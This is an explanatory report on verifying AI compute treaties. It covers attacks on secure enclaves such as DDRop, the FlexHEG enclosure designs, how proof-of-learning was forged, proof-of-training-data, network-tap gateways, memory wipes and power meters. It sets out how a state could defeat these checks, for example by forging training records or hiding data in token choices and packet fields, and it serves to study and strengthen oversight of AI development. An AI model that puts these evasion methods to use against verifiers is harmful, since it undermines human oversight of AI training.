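The attacker must also control the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That is an obstacle for a thief, but a server's owner already controls its operating system. Cost would not stop a state either. The 5,000 misused chips in the earlier example would fill 625 servers with eight chips each, and buying separate equipment for every server would cost less than $625,000. The chips themselves would cost about $250 million, at the $50,000 each that IAPS's figures for export inspections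 imply.

The chipmakers do not dispute the result, but both consider physical attacks outside the scope of their protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's position. Enclave designers have tended to trade physical protection for speed, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, so customers must judge the security of the building separately.

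This choice is defensible for cloud customers, because they can pick a provider with guards and locked cages. Intel adds that the owner of a platform can use its certificates to prove which machines it controls. That proof would not reassure a treaty verifier, because it would only confirm that the machine belongs to the state under suspicion.

The evidence from 2026 is worse for enclaves. In September, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed an attack called DDRop. It requires brief physical access, control of the server's software and a device costing under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. On Intel's newer enclaves, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation, while the effect on AMD's was more limited. The flaw is in the hardware, so a simple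 software patch cannot fix it, and both companies again called the attack out of scope.

Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's reports using only software. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also lists fixes, from December 2025, for an attack that required physical access and that AMD considered out of scope. The makers can therefore repair particular flaws, but they have not promised that their chips will resist an owner who attacks them with physical tools.

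A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of a protocol that uses attestation to set up secure connections. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A treaty verifier would face a similar danger if a compliant server could answer for one that was breaking the rules. A location check would not help if both servers were in the same building.

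Gloria Z thinks these weaknesses are numerous but fixable through years of red-teaming and more open designs. That is plausible for software flaws, but preventing physical attacks would require different hardware or something around the server that keeps attackers away. Until then, a report from an unguarded enclave is good evidence only if the owner is not trying to forge it.

### A separate processor in a protective enclosure

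Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the reporting to a purpose-built processor. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set the goal of a fully open design that could resist tampering, even by states.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how chips could report their use. Engineers would place the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" inside a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could read all data and instructions passing in either direction. It could then sign reports or enforce agreed limits on what the chip does. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the system would erase its secrets, including the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

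This design addresses the attacks of 2025 and 2026 because an intruder would have to get through the enclosure before reaching the memory. This protection depends on the sensors detecting the intrusion. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds a second barrier by requiring the guarantee processor to withstand attacks by someone who has already broken in. It also calls for a reliable clock, which would be needed to enforce a monthly limit on how much training a chip could do.

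FlexHEG remains largely a design on paper. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still need to design and manufacture equipment such as data-monitoring devices and tamper-proof server enclosures, or find suitable existing products. They add that the strongest versions would require new hardware around the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years covers only design and testing, and fitting an add-on version to every chip in a country would take longer.

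Enclosures that destroy their contents could also trigger by mistake. At a site with 100,000 individually enclosed chips, if one enclosure in a thousand did so each year, the operator would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $5 million, and each loss could look like an attempt to cheat. Erasing only the keys would be cheaper, but an inspector would still have to visit before the chip could report again.

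### Sealing the servers that operators already have

A simpler option is to put existing servers in tamper-evident housings, so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened them. Operators could keep their current chips, and the housings would make up for the enclaves' lack of physical protection. One idea is to wrap the hardware in a material with a random structure that nobody could reproduce after cutting through it.

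A housing that only shows signs of tampering does not stop an attack, and inspectors would not see those signs until their next visit. If they come every three months, a state could open a housing just after a visit, steal the key and forge reports until the next one, which could be long enough to finish a forbidden training run. The housings would therefore need cameras, alarms that send a signal at once, or frequent inspections at short notice. Staff would also need to open the housings for repairs, and every authorized opening would give a cheater a chance to tamper with the chips.

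The method would also need a lot of equipment. A site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would need 12,500 housings, each with room for power, cooling and network cables. Nuclear inspectors have long used tamper-evident seals, but a seal on a container of plutonium doesn't have to let out heat or data. Lucid Computing's testbed would try physical tampering on only two servers.

### Chips that both rivals could trust

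Even a perfect enclosure would not protect against a chip that was compromised before it was put inside. A verifier might suspect that chips designed in the rival state give false reports. A state that buys such chips might fear a hidden function that copies secrets or shuts the chips down, and China has already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The optional fuses in the FlexHEG design would add to that fear. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but this would help only if no hidden function could bypass the approval.

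Open designs would let both sides study the chip before anyone makes it. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which develop open designs for security hardware. Some of this hardware is already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. This is good evidence that companies will adopt open security components, but weaker evidence that Nvidia or Huawei would publish the design of an entire AI chip. A separate guarantee processor makes openness easier, because the AI chip's own design could stay secret.

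The factory might not have followed the published design. To check, the parties could pick chips at random, scan them layer by layer, which destroys them, and compare the scans with the design. By the same arithmetic as for other samples, if the scans never missed a change, scanning 300 chips would very probably expose one made to 1 percent of all the chips. Destroying 300 AI chips would cost about $15 million, but destroying the same number of guarantee processors would probably cost much less.

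The weak point is that a scan might not always reveal the change. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its design as an unsolved research problem.

Scanning also cannot detect a copied key, because a copy kept at the factory would leave no trace in the silicon. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify a chip's key could sign convincing reports without having the chip. She considers this the biggest open question. Possible remedies include requiring signatures from several parties' keys and deriving the key from small physical differences like those that Tee and Happel measured.

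If rivals made the hardware jointly, neither would have to rely entirely on the other's factory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that separate parties might design and make the guarantee processor and the enclosure. Two states could also each supply a processor and accept a report only if both processors had signed it. The host could forge its own processor's signature, so the rival would have to rely on the processor it had supplied, which would sit in the host's building. Joint manufacture could therefore solve the problem of a dishonest factory, but the processors would still have to resist physical attack. No trial of joint manufacture between rivals has been published so far.

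Distrust of the chip's maker is also the main reason some researchers prefer to monitor network cables, since a device outside the chip does not have to rely on the chip's own reports.

### A test that would change a skeptic's mind

To count as evidence, a demonstration would need to test a FlexHEG prototype or a sealed server and give the attackers everything a host state would have. Another test of whether physical access can defeat unguarded enclaves is unnecessary.

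At least three independent laboratories should take part, one from each rival state and one from elsewhere. Each would receive complete units to keep, with enough spares to destroy many of them, along with the design documents and full control of the surrounding software. The laboratories would need the best equipment a government could buy for opening and imaging chips. They would have twelve months, during which the builders could not change the design.

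The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Four results would qualify:

- A laboratory extracts a signing key or gets the verifier to accept a false report.
- It hides enough work that the same method, used across a country's declared sites, would free the equivalent of 5,000 chips for three months.
- It opens a unit and returns it without the inspectors noticing.
- It finds a way for the device to leak the host's secrets or disable the chip without permission.

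The laboratories should also report how much time and money it would take to attack each additional chip after the first. An attack that takes six months of work on every chip threatens a treaty much less than one that takes ten minutes per chip after the first success.

Inspectors would also need a blind trial, in which they examined a mixture of altered and untouched units without knowing which were which. If they caught 59 out of 59 altered units, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 95 percent of units altered by the same techniques. If they also cleared 299 out of 299 untouched units, they could be equally confident that their false-alarm rate was below 1 percent. These figures would not apply to techniques that none of the laboratories had thought of.

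Each laboratory would publish every failure it found, including what broke, how long the attack took and what it cost. It could withhold instructions for the attack until the builders had repaired the flaw, but it would still have to report that the attack had worked. A repaired design would undergo a new twelve-month test involving at least one laboratory that had not seen the earlier version.

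## Proving how a model was trained, and why early schemes failed

A proof of training relies less on the chip than a usage report does, since a usage report is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. The prover keeps a detailed record of how it trained a model, and the verifier repeats parts of the work on its own hardware to check that the record is accurate.

The best-known early scheme is *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). It was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check work that a developer outsources to other people's computers. The scheme was designed to catch a thief who has copied a model's weights and claims to have trained the model, and it failed even against that thief. A treaty verifier would instead face a state that has plenty of compute and wants to hide how that compute was used.

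### Proof-of-learning, step by step

While training the model, the prover does four things.

1. It draws the starting weights, *W*₀, at random by a declared method.
2. It saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps. This gives *W*₀, *W*ₖ, *W*₂ₖ and so on up to the final model.
3. It logs the data used at each step, a cryptographic fingerprint of that data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
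4. It encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

The verifier then checks the record.

1. It tests whether *W*₀ looks random. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
2. It measures the distance between neighboring checkpoints and picks the largest jumps in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
3. It re-runs the *k* steps of each chosen segment, using the logged data and settings.
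4. It compares its own result, *W*′, with the logged checkpoint, *W*, and accepts the segment if the distance between them is within a tolerance δ:

*d*(*W*′, *W*) ≤ δ

If any segment fails, the verifier rejects the whole proof.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, and each training step moves it a tenth of the way toward a data point. The weight starts at 0, and the prover saves it every two steps. The first two data points are 10 and 20, so the weight moves to 1 and then to 2.9. The next two are 10 and 30, which move it to 3.61 and then to 6.249. The verifier starts from the saved weight of 2.9, repeats the last two steps on another machine and gets 6.251. This is within the tolerance of 0.01, so the segment passes. If the prover had falsely logged the last data point as 20, the verifier would have got 5.249, which is 1.0 away from the saved weight, and rejected the proof.

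The small mismatch between 6.249 and 6.251 illustrates a real problem. AI software often runs quick speed tests to choose the fastest way to add a long list of numbers, as Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total.

These differences build up. Jia and colleagues measured them on ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.1 percent. Repeating all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave an error of 96 percent, so the repeat ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would have. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut this to 57 percent,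 but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They did not help on ResNet-50, a larger model.

The verifier therefore has to check short segments and accept small errors. It also has to repeat a large share of the training. With a checkpoint every 100 steps and one segment re-run per epoch, it repeats 20,000 of the 78,000 steps, or 26 percent.

### The security claim and how it fell

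Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. They argued mainly that training is hard to reverse. A thief who works backward from the final weights to a random start has to do at least a training step's worth of computation for each step back. They also considered shortcuts that run forward, which they expected the check on the largest jumps to expose. But they did not prove that a forger would be limited to these methods.

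About five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, produced false proofs that passed. The scheme had wrongly assumed that someone who knows only the final weights and the training data cannot quickly find intermediate checkpoints and data to match. Zhang's team reports the range of settings in which a false proof passed and took less time than training. If the time grew in proportion to the length of the false record, the fastest false proofs took about 17 percent as long as honest training for ResNet-20, 38 percent for ResNet-50 and 3 percent for ResNet-18.

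A year after the first refutation, Fang, Jia and colleagues published a second, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). All seven inventors of the scheme co-wrote it. The team found that the first refutation was weaker than it looked, because it let the forger choose the checkpoint interval and the tolerance, which the verifier should set. When they made both ten times smaller for ResNet-50, the forgery stopped working.

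Fang and colleagues then found forgeries that took less computation and did not need this advantage. One exploited the assumption that a single fixed tolerance can be used to separate honest noise from fakery throughout training. It passed even when the verifier checked every segment. They estimate that an honest training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes (running data through the model once), while the forger runs at most one forward pass per segment. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the false proof takes about a 300th of the computation of honest training.

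Another forgery exploited the assumption that if the largest jumps are valid, the rest of the training is too. The forger has to actually train only the segments that the verifier will re-run. For example, if the verifier re-ran five 10-step segments in a 390-step epoch, the forger would have to do about 13 percent of the training.

| Refutation | Assumption that failed | Models tested | Cost of a false proof, relative to training |
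|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Nobody can cheaply find data to fit invented checkpoints | ResNet-20, ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | About 3 to 38 percent |
| Fang and colleagues, on tolerance | One fixed tolerance separates noise from fakery | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 | About 0.3 percent |
| Fang and colleagues, on sampling | The largest jumps represent the whole run | ResNet-20, ResNet-50 | Roughly the share of the work that the verifier re-runs |

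### Why nobody could prove the scheme secure

Fang and colleagues tried patching the scheme with a tolerance that shrinks when the training step is small. This stopped every attack published by then, but they concluded that nobody could prove such a patch secure without a better understanding of how deep learning works. They identified three gaps.

Noise makes the results of honest training vary, so a verifier must accept results within some tolerance. For each training step, there is provably a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest work, but nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the stage of training. If the tolerance is too loose, fakes get through, and if it is too tight, the verifier accuses honest provers.

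To safely check only a sample of a run's steps, the verifier would also need to choose steps that could be valid only if all the others were too. That requires knowing which steps were necessary to reach the final model, and researchers who study training methods have not worked that out.

The last gap is an open question: whether a thief who has a model's final weights can use them to find a valid training path from a random start with less compute than the original training took. Fang and colleagues tried to steer a new model toward a known one by reordering the training data and by inventing new data, and neither worked. This is some evidence that such shortcuts are hard to find, but not proof that none exist. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making proof-of-learning robust against cheaters as an unsolved problem.

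### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offers the fix most relevant to a treaty. It addresses a harder problem, verifying which data produced a given model, and assumes a stronger cheater. Proof-of-learning is meant to stop only forgers who use less compute than honest training requires, whereas proof-of-training-data is meant to stop any computationally feasible attack, including one by a state willing to use as much compute as honest training.

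The scheme keeps the checkpoints and the re-running of segments, and adds two main defenses. One takes away the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both follow from a number called a seed, which the prover has to compute from the data itself:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₐ), *r*)

Here *H* is a cryptographic fingerprint function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, and *r* is a short number that the prover picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Changing a single character in one example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of all the data. A forger therefore cannot tailor an example to a particular moment in training, because editing the example also changes when it is used.

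The other defense uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorization score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Choi and colleagues found that the score usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example, and then fades. If a prover invents checkpoints, the peaks are missing. The verifier can run this test on every segment using only 1 percent of the data, and the new tests together cost about 1.3 percent as much as the training. That figure leaves out any segments that the verifier re-runs.

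They tested the scheme mainly on a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments). They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The tests caught records that joined two different training runs, records with invented checkpoints in the middle, and provers who had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data in a segment.

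Undeclared data is harder to catch. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent of computer code to one segment. The memorization test missed the addition, because the verifier cannot test for examples it doesn't know about. The extra training caused a visible jump in the weights, and re-running the segment exposed the added data. But they say that a prover who adds a modest amount of data in only a few segments would escape detection. In a run with 18 segments, like theirs, a verifier who re-ran two at random would have an 11 percent chance of choosing a single altered one.

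This is a serious weakness for a treaty, because a small amount of the right data may give a model a dangerous skill. The scheme also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data cannot be fixed in advance. Developers of leading models now rely heavily on that kind of training. A prover might also hide changes by misreporting its settings, or combine several attacks that were tested only separately.

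The test runs were tiny by treaty standards. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is around 150,000 times fewer than the strict threshold of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. The memorization effect grew clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed to weaken near the end of training.

Finally, the verifier has to see the prover's data, code and weights. The paper suggests running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, like the neutral data center in the Oxford Martin plan. The verifier would also need hardware that can reproduce segments of the original run.

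### Swapping the data afterward

Some researchers worried that no such scheme could work because of data forging. In data forging, the prover keeps its real checkpoints but replaces the data in the record with other data that would have moved the weights in almost the same way. For example, a company could use this to claim that it never trained on stolen medical records.

Suliman and colleagues tested whether existing forging methods would fool a careful verifier. They measured the honest noise in several kinds of model, including transformers (the type behind today's language models), and compared it with the errors that forging leaves. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance close to the honest noise would therefore catch these attacks.

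They also looked at whether a better forger could match the original step exactly. For simple networks, infinitely many sets of numbers may do so, but almost any real training set has rules. A pixel's brightness, for instance, must be a whole number from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a matching set that follows such rules may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models.

These results make data forging less alarming than it first seemed, but they do not fix the original proof-of-learning scheme. They concern provers who keep their real checkpoints, whereas Fang and colleagues showed that provers can invent checkpoints whose errors are far below a fixed tolerance. The results are also reassuring only if the verifier knows how much noise honest training produces on the prover's hardware, and a state that built its own chips could exaggerate that noise.

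Later work on ownership disputes is less useful for a treaty. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) say that earlier schemes were based on intuition and were soon broken using simple ideas. They broke one recent scheme by slightly changing a known attack. In their own scheme, the verifier tries to reconstruct suitable training data from each claimant's record and rules for the claimant whose reconstructed data trains the best models. This may work when an owner and a thief both claim a model, but a treaty verifier usually has only one claimant, who did train the model and may be lying about something else.

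### What the failures teach about demonstrations

Proof-of-learning had open code, and Zhang and colleagues independently reproduced its published results in the course of breaking the scheme. That would place it at the second of the five grades, independent replication, but the replication showed only that honest proofs passed, which nobody had seriously doubted.

How long a scheme survives is informative only if capable people were trying to break it. The original scheme lasted about five months. The most damaging attacks took another year to appear and came from the people who knew the scheme best. The attackers used small image models and ordinary research hardware, so none of this required a state's resources. In published tests, proof-of-training-data has mostly faced attacks that its authors chose, and they call it an opening proposal. A skeptic should ask who else has attacked it,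 for how long, and whether they could choose their own methods.

A cryptographic reduction would provide stronger evidence. This is a mathematical argument that anyone who could cheat with little computation could also solve a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. Their failures are then evidence that the scheme is secure, even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. The seed in proof-of-training-data comes close to this. If *H* behaves like an ideal random function, a prover can find two related seeds only by guessing and checking. The memorization test is supported only by experiments.

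In principle, a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run could convince a verifier that a committed program and dataset produced a particular model, without revealing any of the three. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2021 that for a computation of *n* basic operations, most such methods need work proportional to *n* log *n*, and called the burden "overwhelming". For 10^24 operations, log *n* is about 80 (in base 2), so the proof could take dozens of times as much work as the training, before counting other overheads. In 2023 Choi and colleagues still considered cryptographic methods impractically slow for this purpose. Proofs about a finished model's answers have less computation to cover than proofs about its training.

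Bit-exact training would be an easier improvement. If a repeated run gave exactly the same digits every time, the verifier could reject any mismatch. Suliman and colleagues consider exact repetition possible when the verifier has the original hardware and software, but unrealistic as a general rule. It would close the gap that noise creates, but it would not help the verifier decide which segments to check.

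### Proving that no other run happened

Even a perfect proof of training establishes only that a declared run took place, but most treaty rules also require the verifier to know that there was no forbidden run. A state could train two models, prove exactly how it trained the permitted one, and not declare the other.

One good record is enough to show that something happened, but to show that something did not happen, the verifier needs a full account of every chip's hours, as in compute accounting. Proofs of training can confirm some of those hours, which gives a state a reason to forge them that is unrelated to stolen models. The state could claim that 5,000 chips had spent three months training a permitted model that it already had. If forging the proof took 1/300 of the computation of honest training, it would occupy about 17 chips for those three months, leaving the rest free for a forbidden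 run.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, who co-wrote the proof-of-training-data paper, proposed a way to look for undeclared training runs. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory. Inspectors would later collect these fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the state would have to show which declared run each one came from. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would point to a hidden one.

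The method could work with modest samples. Suppose 1 percent of a state's chips secretly trained a model for three months. If inspectors took 300 snapshots from random chips at random moments in those months, the chance that at least one came from the secret run would be about 95 percent. If they spread the 300 snapshots over a year, the chance would fall to 53 percent, and they would need about 1,200 snapshots to bring it back to 95.

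A snapshot exposes a hidden run only if the state cannot invent a training record that contains that snapshot. Shavit's proposal therefore depends on a secure proof of training, and Choi and colleagues say that it defined this problem without solving it. The original proof-of-learning scheme was meant to make forging a record take as much compute as training. Even if it had, that would not be enough here, because a state might willingly spend twice the compute on a model that gave it a decisive advantage.

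The snapshots could also be false. As with usage reports, an owner who can replace the chip's software or extract its key could log a permitted model's weights while training a forbidden one.

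## Recording network traffic and re-running samples of the work

Network taps fingerprint all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, so the monitoring doesn't depend on the chips' own reports, which their owner may be able to forge. The verifier later picks some of those fingerprints at random, and a sealed facility repeats the work that supposedly produced the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a device for capturing the fingerprints. MIRI's system overview describes a complete verification system built around such devices. Naci Cankaya led the first paper and wrote the second, so they are not independent endorsements of the approach.

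### One job, from request to verdict

Suppose an operator declares that it uses a group of chips only to answer users' requests with an approved model. Two requests arrive. One reply is 120 tokens long and the other 70, and each token leaves in its own network packet.

1. The tap sees only a stream of bytes. It computes one commitment for every 150 packets, so the first commitment covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second.
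2. An optical splitter sends identical copies of the commitment to both parties. The verifier stores it. The prover recomputes it to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the requests and replies, along with a list of which job each commitment belongs to. It also logs the model, the software and how many requests the chips processed together.
4. Weeks later, the verifier picks this commitment at random, and the prover feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data center.
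5. Computers in the facility recompute the commitment, run the declared model on the two requests and compare the results with the recorded tokens.
6. They check that the model is on the approved list and that the job was inference.
7. If computers trusted by different parties agree, the facility releases a pass. If they find a violation, it identifies only the commitments involved.

A prover that cannot produce data matching the commitment fails outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the parties investigate whether the cause was a false declaration or a technical fault.

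An undeclared training job could show up in several ways. If it used several groups of chips, they would have to exchange weight updates through the taps. No approved model would produce those bytes in reply to a user's request, and the prover could not later invent a harmless conversation with the same fingerprint. A job confined to one group might send nothing out until it finished, but the weights or the new model's answers would then have to leave the group. Training also uses chip time, so the group would produce fewer replies than it should, unless the chips would otherwise have been idle. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge of a data center catch the export of results and do not directly prevent the secret computation.

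The number of checks needed depends on how much data the cheater has to move. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would send out at most about 40 gigabytes of replies per second, or 3,456 terabytes a day. A stolen or secretly trained model of 1 terabyte would be 0.03 percent of that daily total. If every commitment covered the same amount of data, 300 random checks a day would have an 8 percent chance of hitting part of the model, and a 95 percent chance would take about 10,350 checks. Sending the model out more slowly would not help the cheater, because the checks would continue for as long as the transfer did.

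That many checks would still require little compute. At 150 tokens each, they come to about 1.6 million tokens, which one chip producing 2,000 tokens per second could generate in 13 minutes, not counting the time to read the requests. Even if exact re-running were 1,000 times slower, about nine chips could keep up.

### The Oxford gateway

The device Cankaya's team designed sits where the data center's internal network meets the outside world. Besides computing commitments, it removes places where an operator could hide a message. Network packets contain fields the sender can fill in freely, such as port numbers. An outside client that chose port 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes" could send one hidden bit with each request, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests per second. Operators inside the data center could do the same when opening outside connections.

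The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message. If either party chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them. Each party therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

The design removes the need for a processor that both sides trust. Each party relies on its own processors, and glass splitters give it a copy of what the other's processors send. Inspectors can check the simplest kind of splitter, two fused strands of glass, under a microscope. By contrast, MIRI says that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The gateway still needs guards and inspections, since a hidden radio or a second cable would bypass it.

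Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with cheaper parts. A basic version would need one AI server, one gateway and one server to re-run the work. In daily use, the prover would also have to store its traffic. For 100,000 chips, they estimate at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost.

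Nobody has reported building the gateway. The team ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly one eight-thousandth of the estimated traffic from the site with 100,000 chips. The gateway's parts are more mature. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trades, and other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages at 100 gigabits per second. But that device was a reprogrammed network switch, and MIRI thinks a treaty would probably require simpler, purpose-built circuits that are harder to sabotage. The larger uncertainty is whether the assembled gateway would withstand an operator who controls the building.

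### MIRI's layers and its fallback

MIRI's overview assumes that the cheater wants to stay hidden. Openly disabling the network taps would reveal that a state had something to hide, so a cheating state has to defeat every layer at once without leaving a trace. The main layers are the network taps, optional checks on what the chips hold in memory, the sealed facility, defenses against hidden signals, an account of how busy the chips were, and guards.

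The preferred version of the sealed facility contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the facility until their outputs match. Ordinary AI chips can do the heavy computation even if nobody fully trusts them. A simpler, trusted processor gives the chips the input but withholds the answer the prover claimed, so a compromised chip can't just return the expected result.

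The fallback is to replace the facility with zero-knowledge proofs, so that no device controlled by the verifier handles the prover's data. One published system took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. The most advanced models are much larger, and nobody has yet shown how to reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding inside such a proof.

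MIRI wants a system that operators could install in weeks or months for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. No trial has tested these goals. The overview also leaves open what the parties should do when a re-run fails. A flipped bit, a software error and a cheating attempt can produce the same mismatch, so a cheater could blame a malfunction.

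### How exactly can anyone repeat the work?

Rounding errors build up less when the verifier re-runs inference than when it re-runs months of training, but even a tiny error can change the model's next word.

The best results now show exact matches under controlled conditions. According to MIRI, a system called Verde produced identical language-model outputs on several kinds of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of operations and using more precise arithmetic. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, without the original type of chip. It requires the exact weights and software, the way the operator divided the work between chips, and the number of requests processed together. The program is a proof of concept, and he has not optimized its speed.

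Cankaya and colleagues point out that many existing inference programs already give identical results if the verifier has the same hardware and settings. They also cite software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that makes a leading model's computation exactly repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. These examples make exact repetition plausible at scale, but nobody in them was trying to hide anything.

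When re-runs are not exact, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheating operator can hide data in them. For example, when two words are almost equally likely, the operator could choose one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. Rinberg and colleagues tested checks against this on a model with 30 billion weights. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the checks cut the hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token.

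That is still a lot for a big site. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips running at full speed could leak about 40 megabits per second this way. They also give estimates for two other hidden channels.

| How the operator hides data | Estimated capacity | Time to leak a 1-terabyte model | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences in the model's word choices | 40 megabits per second | Under 3 days | Repeat the work exactly |
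| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 2 kilobits per second per link | About 130 years on one link | Fix the number of packets |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Millions of years | Look for unusual failure rates |

The order of packets from different connections could carry much more information than the number of packets could, so the gateway would also have to put the packets in a fixed order.

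If the false-positive rate applies to individual tokens, an honest reply of 1,000 tokens would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag. Checking 300 such replies would produce about 30 flags, so the verifier would have to look for an unusual number of mismatches instead of treating each one as a violation. Rinberg's test measured how well re-execution limits hidden messages in a model's replies, but it did not measure how often a complete system would miss a secret training job or mistake ordinary inference for one.

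### Wiping the chips' memory

A training job has to store its progress between steps. If the verifier could periodically erase everything the chips hold and then let the operator reload only approved models, a secret job would lose that progress unless the operator had moved it elsewhere.

*Memory Wipes* (samdorey) describes Amodo's first test of such a method. The verifier sends a short random number, and the prover's machine uses it to calculate enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows only about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in those locations would have to recalculate the missing values, which should take too long.

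The engineers first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory, plus an attached disk. They then measured how quickly a server with Nvidia H200 chips could generate the data, and used those speeds to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Including the tray's 15 terabytes of disk storage would raise the estimate to more than 24 hours, because a test disk slowed to about 160 megabytes per second once its fast cache was full.

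Moving the disks outside the monitored group of chips might avoid most of that delay. Security is harder to judge from speed measurements alone, because a cheater could secretly attach a faster processor. The server's main processor can perform about 40,900 calculations within the time limit, too few to recalculate a missing value, which takes at least 65,536. A processor 1.7 times as fast could defeat the check unless the verifier made the calculation longer. Review was also valuable, since samdorey had to correct the original wipe times after finding that they left out part of a security requirement.

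The wipe would also have to cover all connected machines at once, or the operator could move data from one to another. The engineers aim to leave less than 1 gibibyte unerased, but that much space could still hold a model with about a billion weights at one byte each. They had not yet measured how long the final questioning would take.

### Power meters and other sensors

Power meters offer a check that depends on neither the network traffic nor the chips' own reports. If the declared jobs should keep 5,000 of a site's 10,000 chips busy, but the meter reading corresponds to 8,000, the verifier would want to know what the other 3,000 were doing. A hidden job on 100 chips would go undetected, because it would fall within the 10 percent error that Lucid Computing's testbed allows.

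An operator could explain the extra electricity by claiming that its declared software was inefficient. Re-running the work exactly would make that claim harder to defend, because it would reveal details of the software and roughly how much chip time the declared work needed. MIRI proposes comparing that chip time with the site's total capacity.

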